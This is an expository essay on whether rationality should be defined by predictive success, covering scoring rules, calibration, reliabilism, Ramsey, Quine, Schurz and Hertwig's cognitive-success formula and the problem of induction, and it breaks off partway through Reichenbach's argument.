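# Defining rationality by predictive success, and judging the reasoning of learned systems

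## What it would mean to define rationality by prediction

Rationality is the standard by which people judge reasoning, belief and choice to be good or bad. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where that standard comes from. Some hold that a way of reasoning is rational solely because it brings success, above all in prediction. Any such view is called a *success account*. Opponents base rationality on how well a belief fits the thinker's evidence, or on rules of logic and probability that apply whether or not following them brings success. The disagreement is sharpest over mathematics, philosophy and ethics, where observations seldom settle a question. It also matters in practice, because engineers now build computer programs by scoring their predictions.

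### Scoring a forecast

Suppose two forecasters, Ruth and Owen, each state the chance of rain for each of five days. Ruth studies the charts and says either 80% or 20%. Owen knows that rain falls on two days in five at this time of year, and says 40% every day. Each forecast's score is its squared error, so lower scores are better. The squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one.

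| Day | Weather | Ruth's forecast | Ruth's error squared | Owen's forecast | Owen's error squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | rain (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Tuesday | dry (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Wednesday | dry (0) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Thursday | rain (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Friday | dry (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.16 | | 0.24 |

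Ruth wins, although her confident mistake on Wednesday costs her sixteen times as much as any of her other days.

A formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score is a *scoring rule*. The squared-error rule goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper from the US Weather Bureau. Brier's worry was that forecasters could "play" the scoring systems of the day by announcing something other than what they believed. Owen's case shows how this can happen. If he believes that the chance of rain is 40% and his employer scores him by the plain, unsquared error, he expects to lose 0.48 by saying 40% and only 0.40 by saying 0%, so he does better to misreport. Under squared error he expects to lose 0.24 by saying 40% and 0.40 by saying 0%, and no other number does as well as the one he believes. Rules with this property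 are *strictly proper*. Brier tried his rule on ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice what the version in the table would give.)

The five days also show that calibration is only part of predictive success. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Owen's calibration is perfect, since he said 40% every day and it rained on two of the five. Ruth's is imperfect, since it rained on two of the three days she called 80% and on neither of the days she called 20%. She still scores better because she can tell wet days from dry ones and Owen cannot. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre,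 splits the Brier score along these lines. The variability of the weather sets a baseline, here 0.24. Ruth's imperfect calibration adds about 0.03 to her score, and her ability to discriminate takes off about 0.11. Both terms are zero for Owen.

A reasoner's beliefs or choices are *coherent* when they agree with one another, whether or not they fit the facts. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain for the same day is incoherent, and this is clear before the weather is known. The total squared error of the two forecasts is 0.52 whether or not it rains, while it would be 0.50 if the forecaster said 50% for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the general theorem behind this example. Under any continuous and strictly proper scoring rule, every set of probabilities that breaks the laws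 of probability scores worse than some coherent set in every possible outcome, and no coherent set is beaten in this way.

Coherence alone guarantees very little. In *Cognitive Success* (2019), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig describe a gambler who repeatedly bets at even odds that a fair die will show a six, and who would be equally willing to take the other side of the bet. They point out that her opinions are coherent and remain so after she has lost her entire fortune. Coherence protects her from a package of bets that loses however the die falls (a "Dutch book"), but it does not make her opinions match the die's actual odds.

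### Believing well and choosing well

The gambler loses money, which raises another distinction, between epistemic and instrumental rationality. In *What Do I Mean By “Rationality”?*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes epistemic rationality as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs and instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values. Here, *epistemic rationality* means reasoning and believing well, whether or not the belief is pleasant or profitable, and *instrumental rationality* means taking effective means to one's goals. The two can conflict. Being certain of recovery may help a patient recover faster, and the certainty then serves the patient's goals even if the medical evidence supports only an even chance.

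Schurz and Hertwig draw a similar line and put their own proposal on the epistemic side. They do not count making money as cognitive success. In their example, knowing the best temperature for roasting meat is a cognitive achievement, while whether to roast meat at all depends on one's view of vegetarianism. Their account of epistemic rationality ties good reasoning to success in prediction, on the grounds that good predictions serve almost any goal.

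### Definition, aim and evidence

"Rationality is about successful prediction" can mean several things. One reading, the *definition claim*, is that good reasoning consists in predictive success, so how well a method predicts settles whether it is rational. Schurz and Hertwig defend a version of this claim. They define cognitive success in terms of successful predictions, and they count inferences to hidden causes and estimates of how useful an action will be as predictions.

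The *aim claim*, that reasoning aims at accurate prediction, is weaker. Reasoning could have this aim and still have standards of its own, as surgery does. Surgery aims at the patient's recovery, but a surgeon can operate faultlessly and lose the patient, because the quality of the operation depends on what the surgeon did given what anyone could know at the time. One can also doubt that prediction is the aim. W. V. Quine, for instance, considered prediction the test of a scientific theory but not the purpose of science.

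The *evidence claim* is weaker again. It holds only that good predictions are a sign of good reasoning and bad predictions a sign of bad reasoning. A coin from Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, shows how this can be true when the definition claim is false. You know that the coin is biased so as to land heads 60% of the time, and you are 60% confident of heads on each of a hundred tosses. It lands heads thirty times. Your average squared error is 0.30. Somebody who said 30% throughout, because thirty is a lucky number, scores 0.21. If actual success defined good reasoning, the numerologist would have reasoned better than you did, which is very hard to believe. (A run that bad is about a one-in-a-billion event. But three heads or fewer in ten tosses turns up about once in eighteen tries, and with exactly three the two scores are the same as before.)

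Suppose a spectator who does not know the coin's bias hears you say 60%, counts thirty heads, and concludes that you misjudged the coin. The conclusion is wrong but reasonable, since people who say 60% and see 30% have usually misjudged something. Your record is evidence of how well you reason, but it can mislead people about that, which would be impossible if being rational just meant having a good record.

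Dorst argues that the strength of such evidence depends on what the observer knows. Suppose Calvin is 80% confident in each of his fifty answers on a test. Before seeing the results, you think his evidence might warrant an average confidence anywhere from 60% to 99%, with each figure equally likely. If 70% of his answers turn out to be right, your confidence that he was substantially overconfident (that his evidence warranted less than 75%) should rise from 37.5% to 78%. But if you also learn that the test was tricky, in a way that lowers the share of right answers you would expect from rational opinions by ten percentage points, the same result should *lower* that confidence to 22%. Sometimes it is certain beforehand that rational confidence won't match the observed frequency. Dorst imagines an urn with sixty double-headed and forty double-tailed coins, from which someone will draw one coin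 and toss it ten times. The rational confidence in heads on each toss is 60%, but the coin will land heads either every time or never.

This complicates a large body of psychological research that infers irrational overconfidence from poor calibration. Track records are still useful, however. For most test-takers, on most questions, an observer has no special knowledge of traps and can fairly infer poor reasoning from a poor record.

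### One belief, a method, and what one could expect of it

The coin example counts against the definition claim only if "success" means how things actually turned out. A defender of the claim can apply it to methods instead of single beliefs, and can define success as expected rather than actual success.

Ruth's forecast of rain for Wednesday was wrong, but one dry day is at most weak evidence that she reasoned badly. Bronfman argues in *Rationality in Hindsight* that, in a wide range of cases, the failure of a predicted event to occur is some evidence that it was not rational to expect it. Bronfman treats "it was rational to expect rain" as a hypothesis. We should be more confident of rain if ideal reasoning from the evidence favours it than if it does not, much as we would defer to an expert who had the same evidence. A dry day is therefore evidence against the hypothesis, as a failed prediction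 is against any other. Bronfman takes seriously the worry that this argument merely rationalises hindsight bias, and claims only that the dry day is some evidence, which may be slight.

Judging the method gives a firmer verdict. *Reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman first worked out in 1979, holds that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process behind it. The versions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls global judge a type of process by how it performs across all or many of its uses. A lucky guess is then unjustified, while a forecast from a reliable method is justified even if it turns out to be wrong. Reliabilism is similar to the predictive account but broader, since it counts true beliefs of every kind and not only predictions. Even so, a whole method can have bad luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's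 *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes a thinker who shares our outlook but whose methods are wholly unreliable. Many people are convinced that her beliefs are no less justified than ours.

This is the appeal of *expected success*, which is the sum of the scores a method would receive in each possible state of the world, each weighted by the probability of that state. If *A*(*c*, *s*) is the accuracy of a set of opinions *c* in state *s*, and *p*(*s*) is the probability of *s*, then the expected accuracy of *c* is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *A*(*c*, *s*) over all states. By this measure, your 60% for the biased coin was better than the numerologist's 30%, however the tosses fell.

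The difficulty is deciding whose probabilities *p* should represent. If they are the reasoner's own, the standard is too easy to meet, because under a strictly proper rule every coherent reasoner expects her own opinions to score best. The gambler with the die expects a lower squared error from her even odds on a six (0.25) than from the correct probability of one in six (0.36). The objective chances reverse the ranking, with an expected error of 0.25 for her odds and 0.14 for the correct probability. But a careful thinker may not know the objective chances, and would then count as irrational only because she lacked information. The natural remedy is to use the probabilities that the thinker's evidence supports, and this relies on the notion of rational belief that success was supposed to define.

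Miriam Schoenfield's *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* approaches the same problem through a game show. Bill must bet on whether it will rain tomorrow. He can take a pill that gives him whatever confidence in rain is rational on his evidence, without knowing in advance what that will be, or he can pick any number he knows to be irrational. If he wants to do well, he should plausibly take the pill. Schoenfield asks what connection between rationality and accuracy would explain this, and compares two answers. On the first, the rational way to form beliefs is the plan that would be best for accuracy to *follow*. On the second, it is the plan that would be best for accuracy to *make*, given that people do not always carry out their plans correctly. An elaborate method may be the best to follow but not the best to plan on, so "expected success" does not yet name a single standard.

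### Where no outcome comes in

All of this assumes that an outcome eventually arrives, and in pure mathematics it is hard to say what the outcome would be. For example, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add one, the result leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list is complete. No step of this proof reports an observation, and no later observation settles whether Euclid was right. One could score mathematicians on how confident they were in a conjecture before somebody proved or refuted it. But the proof or refutation would then determine the outcome, so the score would assume that proving is a good way to reason.

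Schurz and Hertwig rate deduction as fully valid but low in applicability in empirical domains, where exceptionless rules are rare. They justify one basic rule of inference (from "p" and "if p then q", infer "q") by proving that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and they count this as a justification by consequences. But the proof shows that the rule preserves truth, not that it has produced accurate forecasts, so a critic can fairly ask whether predictive success is still what justifies the rule.

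Learned systems are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, and scoring is part of how they are made. To train a large language model, developers have the program assign a probability to each possible next fragment of a text, score it by the probability it gave to the fragment that came next, and adjust its internal numbers to improve the score. Further training usually follows, on human ratings or on tasks with checkable answers. The text-prediction score does not measure rationality, because the best prediction of how a page of astrology continues is more astrology. A system can therefore be excellent at predicting text and still give poor answers about the planets, so anyone who defines rationality by predictive success has to specify which predictions count.

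Those who define rationality by predictive success also have to say whose probabilities determine expected success, and what they would use in place of an outcome when none arrives. Opponents who define rationality as fitting the evidence have to explain why anyone should want to be rational if beliefs that fit the evidence don't tend to turn out true. Both sides also need to explain how someone should decide whether to trust a learned system on a question that nobody can check, given its answers and perhaps its score on past questions and a written account of its steps.

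## The case for judging reasoning by whether it works

In his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that a reasonable belief is one that comes from a habit of thought that tends to lead to truth. He thought people should want to be reasonable because they act on their beliefs, and true beliefs serve them better than false ones. He credited almost all of this discussion to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, fills in steps that Ramsey left out and argues that he anticipated Goldman's reliabilism by half a century.

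### Habits instead of single opinions

Ramsey thought that the highest ideal, always having a true opinion and being certain of it, was "more suited to God than to man". Human beings think by general rules, or habits, which we can judge by how well they do over all the occasions on which they operate. We can then praise or blame an opinion for the habit that produced it, and not only for being true or false.

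Ramsey gives the example of a person who expects yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, always with the same degree of confidence. He argues that the best degree is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome. If 80 in 100 are, the best habit produces 80% confidence.

Squared error gives the same answer. If a proportion *p* of the toadstools are unwholesome and the habit produces confidence *q*, the average squared error is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the last term depends on the habit, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. With *p* at 0.8, the average error is 0.16 for a habit of 80% confidence, 0.20 for certainty, and 0.25 for 50% confidence.

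Ramsey, who wrote long before Brier, argued from the actions that beliefs lead to. Suppose 80 of a hundred toadstools are unwholesome, and a hungry forager gains 3 points from eating a wholesome one and loses 1 from eating an unwholesome one. Eating them all would gain 60 points and lose 80, so the forager should leave them alone, and one who is 80% confident that each is unwholesome does. A forager who is only 70% confident expects to gain 0.2 points per toadstool, eats them all and ends up 20 points down. Too much confidence can also lead to a worse result. If a wholesome toadstool is worth 5 points, eating them all gains 20 points overall, but a forager who is 90% confident that each is unwholesome leaves them alone.

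Judging habits keeps bad luck, such as yours with the biased coin, from counting against a thinker, and it also settles whose probabilities count. Tang stresses that Ramsey requires confidence to match the actual frequencies, whether or not the thinker knows them. A villager who picked up his 80% confidence about toadstools from his grandmother, and has never checked it, therefore has a reasonable opinion. This standard is attractive if one wants to say that children and animals can reason well. But it also means that a careful person with misleading information can be unreasonable with no way of finding out.

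One still has to say which cases the frequency covers. Tang imagines that many yellow toadstools are unwholesome but invisible to us, while the few we see are wholesome. The proportion of unwholesome ones is then high among all yellow toadstools but low among those that anyone forms beliefs about. Ramsey's toadstool passage points to the high figure, but he also judges a habit by the "proportion in which the habit leads to truth", which fits the low one. The low figure seems the better choice for somebody deciding what to eat.

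A forecaster like Owen, who says 40% every day, poses a harder problem. His habit passes Ramsey's test perfectly, even if he ignores a black sky. Under Tang's remedy, confidence of 40% is justified if beliefs resting on the thinker's grounds are true about 40% of the time, and if the thinker has no fuller set of grounds for which the frequency is different. A forecaster who has seen the black sky and still says 40% fails this standard. Opponents of the success account will notice that the standard refers to the thinker's evidence, but frequencies still determine what that evidence supports.

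### Which benefits count

Ramsey called his view "a kind of pragmatism" because it judges mental habits by whether they work. An obvious objection is that wishful thinking sometimes works too, by making people happy or brave, and few people would call it good reasoning for that reason.

Ramsey replied that only what he called primary utility counts, which is the usefulness a belief has through being true. In his example, a man who believes in hell gives up certain pleasures to stay out of it. This is useful to him if hell exists, but otherwise he has wasted opportunities for enjoyment. Giving up those pleasures may also save him from disasters in this life, but Ramsey considered such consequences irrelevant to whether the belief is true. On Tang's reading, they are equally irrelevant to whether it is reasonable.

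William James, Peirce's friend and the best-known pragmatist of the time, was less strict. Klemick (2017), in *Prospects for an Objective Pragmatism*, quotes James as saying that the workings of his opinion, "I being what I am, make it perfectly true for me", even while somebody else holds the contrary opinion. Richard Rorty later summed up James's idea of truth as "what is good for us to believe". If every benefit counts, the comfort or good conduct that comes from believing in hell counts in the belief's favour. Peirce was careful to distance himself from this doctrine, parts of which he thought contrary to sound logic. Klemick explains that a belief can be useful to someone merely because he holds other false beliefs, and that a true belief can be useless to someone who lacks some other piece of knowledge.

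A success account does better with Ramsey's restriction than without it. The patient whose unsupported certainty helps her recover has gained something, but her habit of believing what she would like to be true will mislead her about most other things. The restriction still needs a defence, because it is odd to ignore some of a belief's usefulness if usefulness is what matters. Tang argues on Ramsey's behalf that habits that lead to truth generally serve our desires better than habits that do not, and that most everyday beliefs are unlike the comforting ones. This is a plausible generalisation about human life, but it leaves room for exceptions.

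Ramsey was also prepared to change the meaning of "reasonable". In a note on reasonable degrees of belief, he wrote that asking whether it would be reasonable to think something simply means asking whether it is "what usually happens in such a case". Tang compares this with what philosophers now call conceptual engineering, designing a concept for a purpose instead of describing how people already use it. Anyone who reads Ramsey this way will be less troubled by examples in which his standard departs from ordinary usage, because the question is then what we want the word for.

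### Prediction as the test of a theory

Ramsey's argument gives prediction no special role. He applied it to memory as well as to toadstools, and said that how much we should trust a feeling of remembering depends on how often such feelings turn out to be correct. The American logician W. V. Quine gave a reason for putting prediction at the centre, at least in science. Information about the world reaches us only through our senses, so we can test a theory only by what it implies we will observe.

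Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, illustrates this with field mineralogists who find an unfamiliar pink crystal and call it litholite. One of them guesses its chemical composition. Together with the chemistry they already accept, the guess implies that any piece of litholite will give off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. They heat a piece and sniff. If they smell the gas, the guess has survived a test but has not been proved. If they don't, the guess or some of the accepted chemistry is false, and they have to decide what to give up. Quine advises them to disturb the rest of their beliefs as little as possible and to keep the theory simple, but only as means to success in future predictions.

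Quine's support for the success account is limited, because he thinks the main purposes of science are understanding and technology. Prediction decides the game of science as runs and outs decide a game of baseball. He means this as a description of part of what makes an activity science, not as a norm. Fiction and poetry are what he calls "other good language games". If extraordinary evidence convinced scientists that telepathy was real, they would still be doing science so long as they tested the resulting theory by predicting what people will sense. Callaway (1991), in *W.V. Quine and the Pursuit of Truth*, points out that this leaves little hope for a science that gives understanding but makes no predictions.

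Quine describes the part of epistemology that gives advice as a chapter of engineering, "the technology of anticipating sensory stimulation". It includes statistics, a warning against soothsayers, and a list of virtues to look for in a hypothesis, such as simplicity, generality and modesty. Just as an engineer can tell you how to build a bridge if you want one, Quine can tell you how to reason if you want to anticipate what you will observe. This is weaker than the claim that reasoning well consists in predicting successfully.

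The advice applies very widely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine counted psychology, economics, sociology and even history as science, and treated as scientific any statement that contributes, however slightly, to a theory that people can test by prediction. But his only answer to someone who asks why she should care about prediction is that those who don't are playing some other game.

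### A definition, a formula and a moral premise

Schurz and Hertwig try to supply the missing answer. They place their account in the tradition of Quine and go further by defining success in terms of prediction. They use "prediction" in a broad sense that includes practical choices. Suppose two websites offer rival methods for choosing a car. For Schurz and Hertwig, claiming that one method suits men in their twenties better means predicting that the young men who use it will later be more satisfied with their cars than those who use the other. Choosing a job, a spouse or a medical treatment also involves such predictions.

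The formula has two factors:

cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability

*Ecological validity* is the method's average score over the predictions it gives, where each score is the maximum possible score minus a loss that grows with the error. *Applicability* is the share of the intended cases in which the method gives a prediction. Cognitive success is the product of the two. For example, on a temperature scale from −20°C to 40°C, a forecast that is 3 degrees out scores 57 out of 60, or 0.95. If a method is always 3 degrees out but gives a forecast on only 30 days in 100, its cognitive success is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A method that gives a forecast every day and is always 12 degrees out has a cognitive success of 0.80.

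Multiplying the two factors cancels the number of predictions given, so cognitive success is the total score divided by the number of intended cases. When the lowest possible score is zero, as it often is, giving no prediction scores the same as giving the worst possible one, so a method can never lose by guessing. But someone who declines to answer because the evidence is poor would usually seem more reasonable than someone who makes up a number. A scale on which bad predictions score below zero avoids this problem, and Schurz and Hertwig use one in their main example.

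They hold that good predictions serve almost any goal because every practical decision includes a prediction about which available action will turn out best. Cooks, clerks, pilots, and politicians of the left and right all need to make such predictions well. In a note, they admit an exception for placebos, but they think such cases are rare and add that understanding how placebos work can itself be useful.

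They also admit that usefulness alone does not yield a norm. Exercise improves fitness, but to conclude that people should exercise, one must also assume that fitness is good. Their argument therefore needs the value premise that helping people attain their personal goals is by and large good. They call this premise a moral intuition, not one about how to reason. The distinction matters to them because they reject intuitions about correct reasoning as a foundation for the rules of reasoning.

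Most people would grant that successful prediction helps with nearly every goal, but it is less clear that this premise supports a definition of rationality. Money and good health also help with nearly every goal, and nobody defines rationality as being rich or healthy. Schurz and Hertwig can fairly reply that predicting is part of deciding, whereas being healthy is not. But an opponent can agree that good decisions require predictions and still hold that those predictions need to be reasonable rather than successful, even though one hopes they will succeed.

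The premise is also hard to reconcile with a simple average. People's goals make some predictions far more important than others. For a doctor's patients, one wrong prediction about a fatal dose can outweigh a hundred correct ones about colds. Schurz and Hertwig allow the loss function to vary with the task, so they could penalise the fatal error heavily. But the more they adjust scores in this way, the more a method's cognitive success depends on particular goals, whereas they presented cognitive success as the core of rationality that stays the same whatever one's goals are.

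### Fitting the method to the environment

Hertwig's side of the collaboration comes from research on *ecological rationality*, associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues. On this view, how rational a strategy is depends on how well it suits the structure of the environment in which someone uses it for a given task. The researchers run tournaments between simple rules of thumb and elaborate calculations to find out which do well in which environments.

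In one tournament, strategies had to choose between two lotteries without knowing the odds, and learned about each lottery by sampling its payouts. The tournament had twenty kinds of environment, with 6,000 choices in each. A very simple strategy, the "equiprobable" rule, averages the different payouts it has seen from each lottery, ignoring how often each one came up, and picks the lottery with the higher average. After five samples from each lottery, it scored 93.1%, against 94.0% for a strategy that also used the observed frequencies. After fifty samples, the equiprobable rule scored 93.7% and the other strategy scored 99.3%. Ignoring the frequencies therefore lowers the score very little while they are unreliable, and more once there is enough data to estimate them. Some rules of thumb are bad, and one called "least-likely" never scored above 64.3%.

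This is useful evidence about which shortcuts to take, but it cannot show that expected value is the wrong standard for choosing between lotteries, because a score of 100% in this tournament means always picking the lottery with the higher expected value. The researchers took that standard from decision theory and tested shortcuts for meeting it.

When success can be measured independently, experiments can refute the norms in Schurz and Hertwig's account, unlike those of its rivals. This is probably the account's most attractive feature. Suppose psychologists treat a statistical technique such as logistic regression as the correct way to predict from a set of clues, and find that people reason differently. They would normally conclude that people are irrational. Schurz and Hertwig would compare the accuracy of both, and if the people predicted better from the same clues, they would stop recommending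 the technique.

### Four ways to reason from "birds can fly"

Schurz and Hertwig's most detailed comparison is between systems of logic. "Birds can fly" is an *uncertain conditional* because it is true of most birds but not all. Suppose all we know about birds is that 95% can fly and 95% have wings. Logicians have proposed several sets of rules for what we may infer. Four of them, called O, P, Z and QC, form a series from cautious to bold.

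System O permits a conclusion only if it is certain to be at least as probable as the least probable premise it rests on. Under System O, we can infer little more than that 95% of birds that are either male or not male, meaning all birds, can fly. Under System P, we can also infer that at least 90% of birds with wings can fly. We get the 90% by adding the premises' shortfalls (5% and 5%) and subtracting the total from 100%.

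Z permits default assumptions. It lets us conclude that 95% of male birds can fly, on the assumption that sex makes no difference unless the premises indicate otherwise. This is sensible, but the same rule supports the conclusion that 95% of newly hatched birds can fly. QC treats uncertain conditionals as if they had no exceptions. If we learn that birds that are penguins cannot fly, Z makes us withdraw the conclusion that they can, whereas QC lets us conclude both that they can and that they cannot. (Schurz and Hertwig illustrate QC with a different step, from "birds can fly" to "things that cannot fly are not birds". But Thorn and Schurz (2013), in *A Utility Based Evaluation of Logico-Probabilistic Systems*, explain that Z allows this step too, unless other premises conflict with it.)

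Schurz and the philosopher Paul Thorn compared the systems using simulations in *Reward versus risk in uncertain inference* (2012). Each simulated world had four yes-or-no features, and so sixteen possible states, to which the computer assigned random probabilities. The computer then randomly picked four conditionals, each with a probability of at least 0.7, as premises. The task was to work out the probabilities of other conditionals, such as "if *a* and not *b*, then *c*". Four features allow 464 conditionals in which no feature appears twice, leaving 460 intended predictions after the four premises are excluded.

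In the version that Schurz and Hertwig report, a conclusion scores 1 minus three times its error, so an exact answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by a third scores 0. The zero point is a third because two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. Guessing would therefore score zero on average, and answers with larger errors score below zero. The average errors in the table follow from the average scores.

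| System | Share of the 460 cases with a conclusion | Average score per conclusion | Average error | Total score | Cognitive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.03 | 4.6 | 0.009 |
| P | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.011 |
| Z | 10.5% | 0.47 | 0.18 | 22.5 | 0.049 |
| QC | 22.9% | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.5 | 0.018 |

Z's figure is easy to check. It gave conclusions in 10.5% of 460 cases, or about 48, with a total score of 22.5. Dividing 22.5 by 48 gives the average of 0.47, and 0.47 × 0.105 is 0.049, as is 22.5 divided by 460. (The same division for O gives 0.010 and not 0.009, presumably because of rounding in the published figures.)

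O comes last although its conclusions are the most accurate. It reached a conclusion in only about five of 460 cases, so even if every one had been exactly right, its cognitive success would have been only about 0.01. QC permits too many conclusions. It permits everything Z permits and about 57 more conclusions, but its total is 14 points lower, so the additional conclusions lost about a quarter of a point each. Z scores highest because its default assumptions are right often enough to outweigh the mistakes.

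Whether this makes O the least rational of the four depends on the penalty for a mistake. On this scale, a missing conclusion scores the same as an average guess. Suppose instead that we deducted half a point for each conclusion relied on, perhaps because somebody has to check it. O and P would then finish with about 2 points each, Z slightly below zero and QC at about −44. A builder who wants a guarantee that the roof will hold has good reason to prefer O or P, and the table does not show that she is wrong.

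Schurz and Hertwig report that the ranking was the same under four scoring rules, which is reassuring but does not cover a fixed cost of this kind. Thorn and Schurz had doubts about some of the rules. The rule behind the table gives a slightly negative score to a system that concludes the probability is *at least* 0.6 when it is really 0.95, even though that conclusion is true and informative. They suspected that their earlier rules had penalized QC in particular too heavily, and tried one based on bets. A bettor whose conclusion is "at least *r*" gets one chance to buy a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. The price is set at random between $0 and $1, and the bettor buys if it is below *r*. If the true probability is *p*, the expected gain is *rp* − *r*²/2, which is highest when *r* equals *p* and stays positive until *r* is twice *p*. This rule is lenient, since concluding 0.9 when the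 truth is 0.5 makes a small profit, whereas it loses points under the original rule. QC did much better under the betting rule, but Z still offered the best balance, and Thorn and Schurz concluded that a slightly bolder version of Z might do better still.

The simulated worlds are a more serious limitation. Thorn and Schurz (2016), in *Qualitative probabilistic inference under varied entropy levels*, note that the random method tended to produce rather disorderly worlds. They measure disorder by *entropy*, which here runs from 0, when one of the sixteen states is certain, to 4, when all are equally likely. If strict laws make *a* and *b* always go together, and likewise *c* and *d*, only four states remain, and the entropy is 2 if these are equally likely. Schurz and Hertwig report that Z performs best where entropy is not low, and they leave tests in natural environments to future work.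 Z's success was therefore shown in worlds generated largely at random. Applying the result to birds, diseases or elections requires some reason to think that the relevant part of our world is similarly disorderly.

### Explanations and causes

Critics may object that an account based on prediction neglects explanation. A falling barometer predicts a storm well but does not explain it, and a science made up only of such correlations would be incomplete.

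Schurz and Hertwig answer that knowing causes also brings predictive success, because it lets us predict what will happen if we intervene. Pushing the barometer's needle down does not cause a storm, but a forecaster who knows only the correlation might think it does. They add that explanations which unify many phenomena tend to be better confirmed, and that better confirmed theories tend to predict better. They deliberately exclude only explanations whose sole merit is a feeling of understanding.

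The reply about intervention is convincing for causes that people can manipulate, but less so for the distant past. Suppose someone claims that the world sprang into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils, archives and apparent memories. This hypothesis leads to the same predictions as the ordinary view of the Earth's history about everything that anyone will observe from now on, and about the results of every intervention. Almost everybody thinks it would be unreasonable to accept it, but no record of predictions could favour either view.

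Schurz and Hertwig count inferences to possible causes as predictions, but their formula scores a prediction by its distance from an observed value, and they state in a note that cognitive success rests only on predictions of measurable events, not on theoretical posits. A hypothesis about a hidden cause can therefore score only through its observable consequences, and the rival hypotheses here have the same ones. Unification doesn't break the tie either. The ordinary view may well unify more, but they value unification because it goes with predictive success, and here there is no extra predictive success. They could appeal, as Ramsey would, to the general record of whatever habit of thought leads people to prefer the ordinary view. But it is difficult to describe that habit in a way that lets its past successes count in a case where success can't be observed.

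### Who decides what a method is for

Applicability depends on how many cases people intend a method to cover. Schurz and Hertwig rightly include the word "intended", since a hammer is no worse for being unable to drill holes. They also foresee that someone could protect a poor method by claiming it was meant only for the easy cases. To prevent this, they say that a method's intended cases are a matter of fact about what its users, taken together, use it for.

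In the study of conditionals, though, the researchers chose the 460 cases and applied them to all four systems. Suppose a survey found that people expect an answer from O only when they need a guaranteed conclusion. Under the official definition, O's applicability would rise to 100% and its cognitive success to 0.92. If Z's users expected an answer in all 460 cases, Z would stay at 0.049, and the ranking would reverse even though neither system had changed. A fair comparison needs the same cases for both systems, and the users' separate purposes don't provide them.

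Somebody therefore has to choose the intended cases. A defender of the account can say that this is harmless, because a person comparing methods always has a job in mind and can list the cases it involves. That fits ecological rationality well, and it is good practical advice for anyone choosing between two weather services. It also means that the formula ranks methods for a job and does not show which method is rational without qualification. If a job involves no observable predictions, as with proving a theorem in pure mathematics, the number of intended cases is zero and the formula gives no score.

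## What theorems about prediction can justify

Even when the formula gives a score, it covers only predictions whose outcomes are known. Anyone who uses the score to choose a method for future predictions also needs a reason to expect that methods that have predicted well will continue to do so. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can give such a reason.

*Induction* means projecting observed patterns onto unobserved cases, as when someone who has known only dry Augusts expects the next one to be dry. Logic does not justify this step, because a wet August after many dry ones involves no contradiction. Observation does not justify it either, because nobody has observed next August. Nor does induction's past success, because expecting that success to continue is itself an induction. Hume concluded that people project the past onto the future out of habit and cannot justify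 doing so.

### The circular defence

Some twentieth-century philosophers thought that induction could support itself in this way without harm, but Wesley Salmon showed in 1957 that the same kind of argument can be made for *counter-induction*, the rule of predicting the opposite of what the past suggests. Counter-induction has a terrible record, so its defender can argue, by counter-induction, that it will succeed in future. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2021) compares this argument with the inductive one. Both start from a true premise and apply the rule they defend, but their conclusions cannot both be true, so an argument of this form supports neither rule.

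Counter-induction can even succeed. Suppose a simple inductive rule predicts whichever of rain and dry weather has been more common so far, and predicts rain if they are level. If the weather alternates, starting with a dry day, the rule is wrong every day and the opposite rule is right every day. A person would soon notice the alternation and predict it, but that means switching to another inductive rule, which would fail on other sequences.

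Reliabilists can reply that if nature is regular, induction is reliable and its conclusions are justified, even if no one can prove that it is reliable. Schurz objects that the same reasoning justifies counter-induction if nature is irregular in a way that makes counter-induction reliable. Someone choosing between the two rules has only the rules' past records to go on, and the dispute is about how much those records should count.

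### The best method available

In the 1930s the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but he tried to show that it will succeed if any method does. He compared someone who reasons inductively to a fisherman who does not know whether there are fish in the sea but takes his net anyway, since he loses nothing by carrying it.

Reichenbach's argument concerned the *straight rule*, which is to expect an event to happen as often in future as it has so far. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, divides the argument into two cases. If the frequency of the event settles towards a limit as observations accumulate, the straight rule will find that limit. If it does not, Reichenbach thought, no method can succeed.

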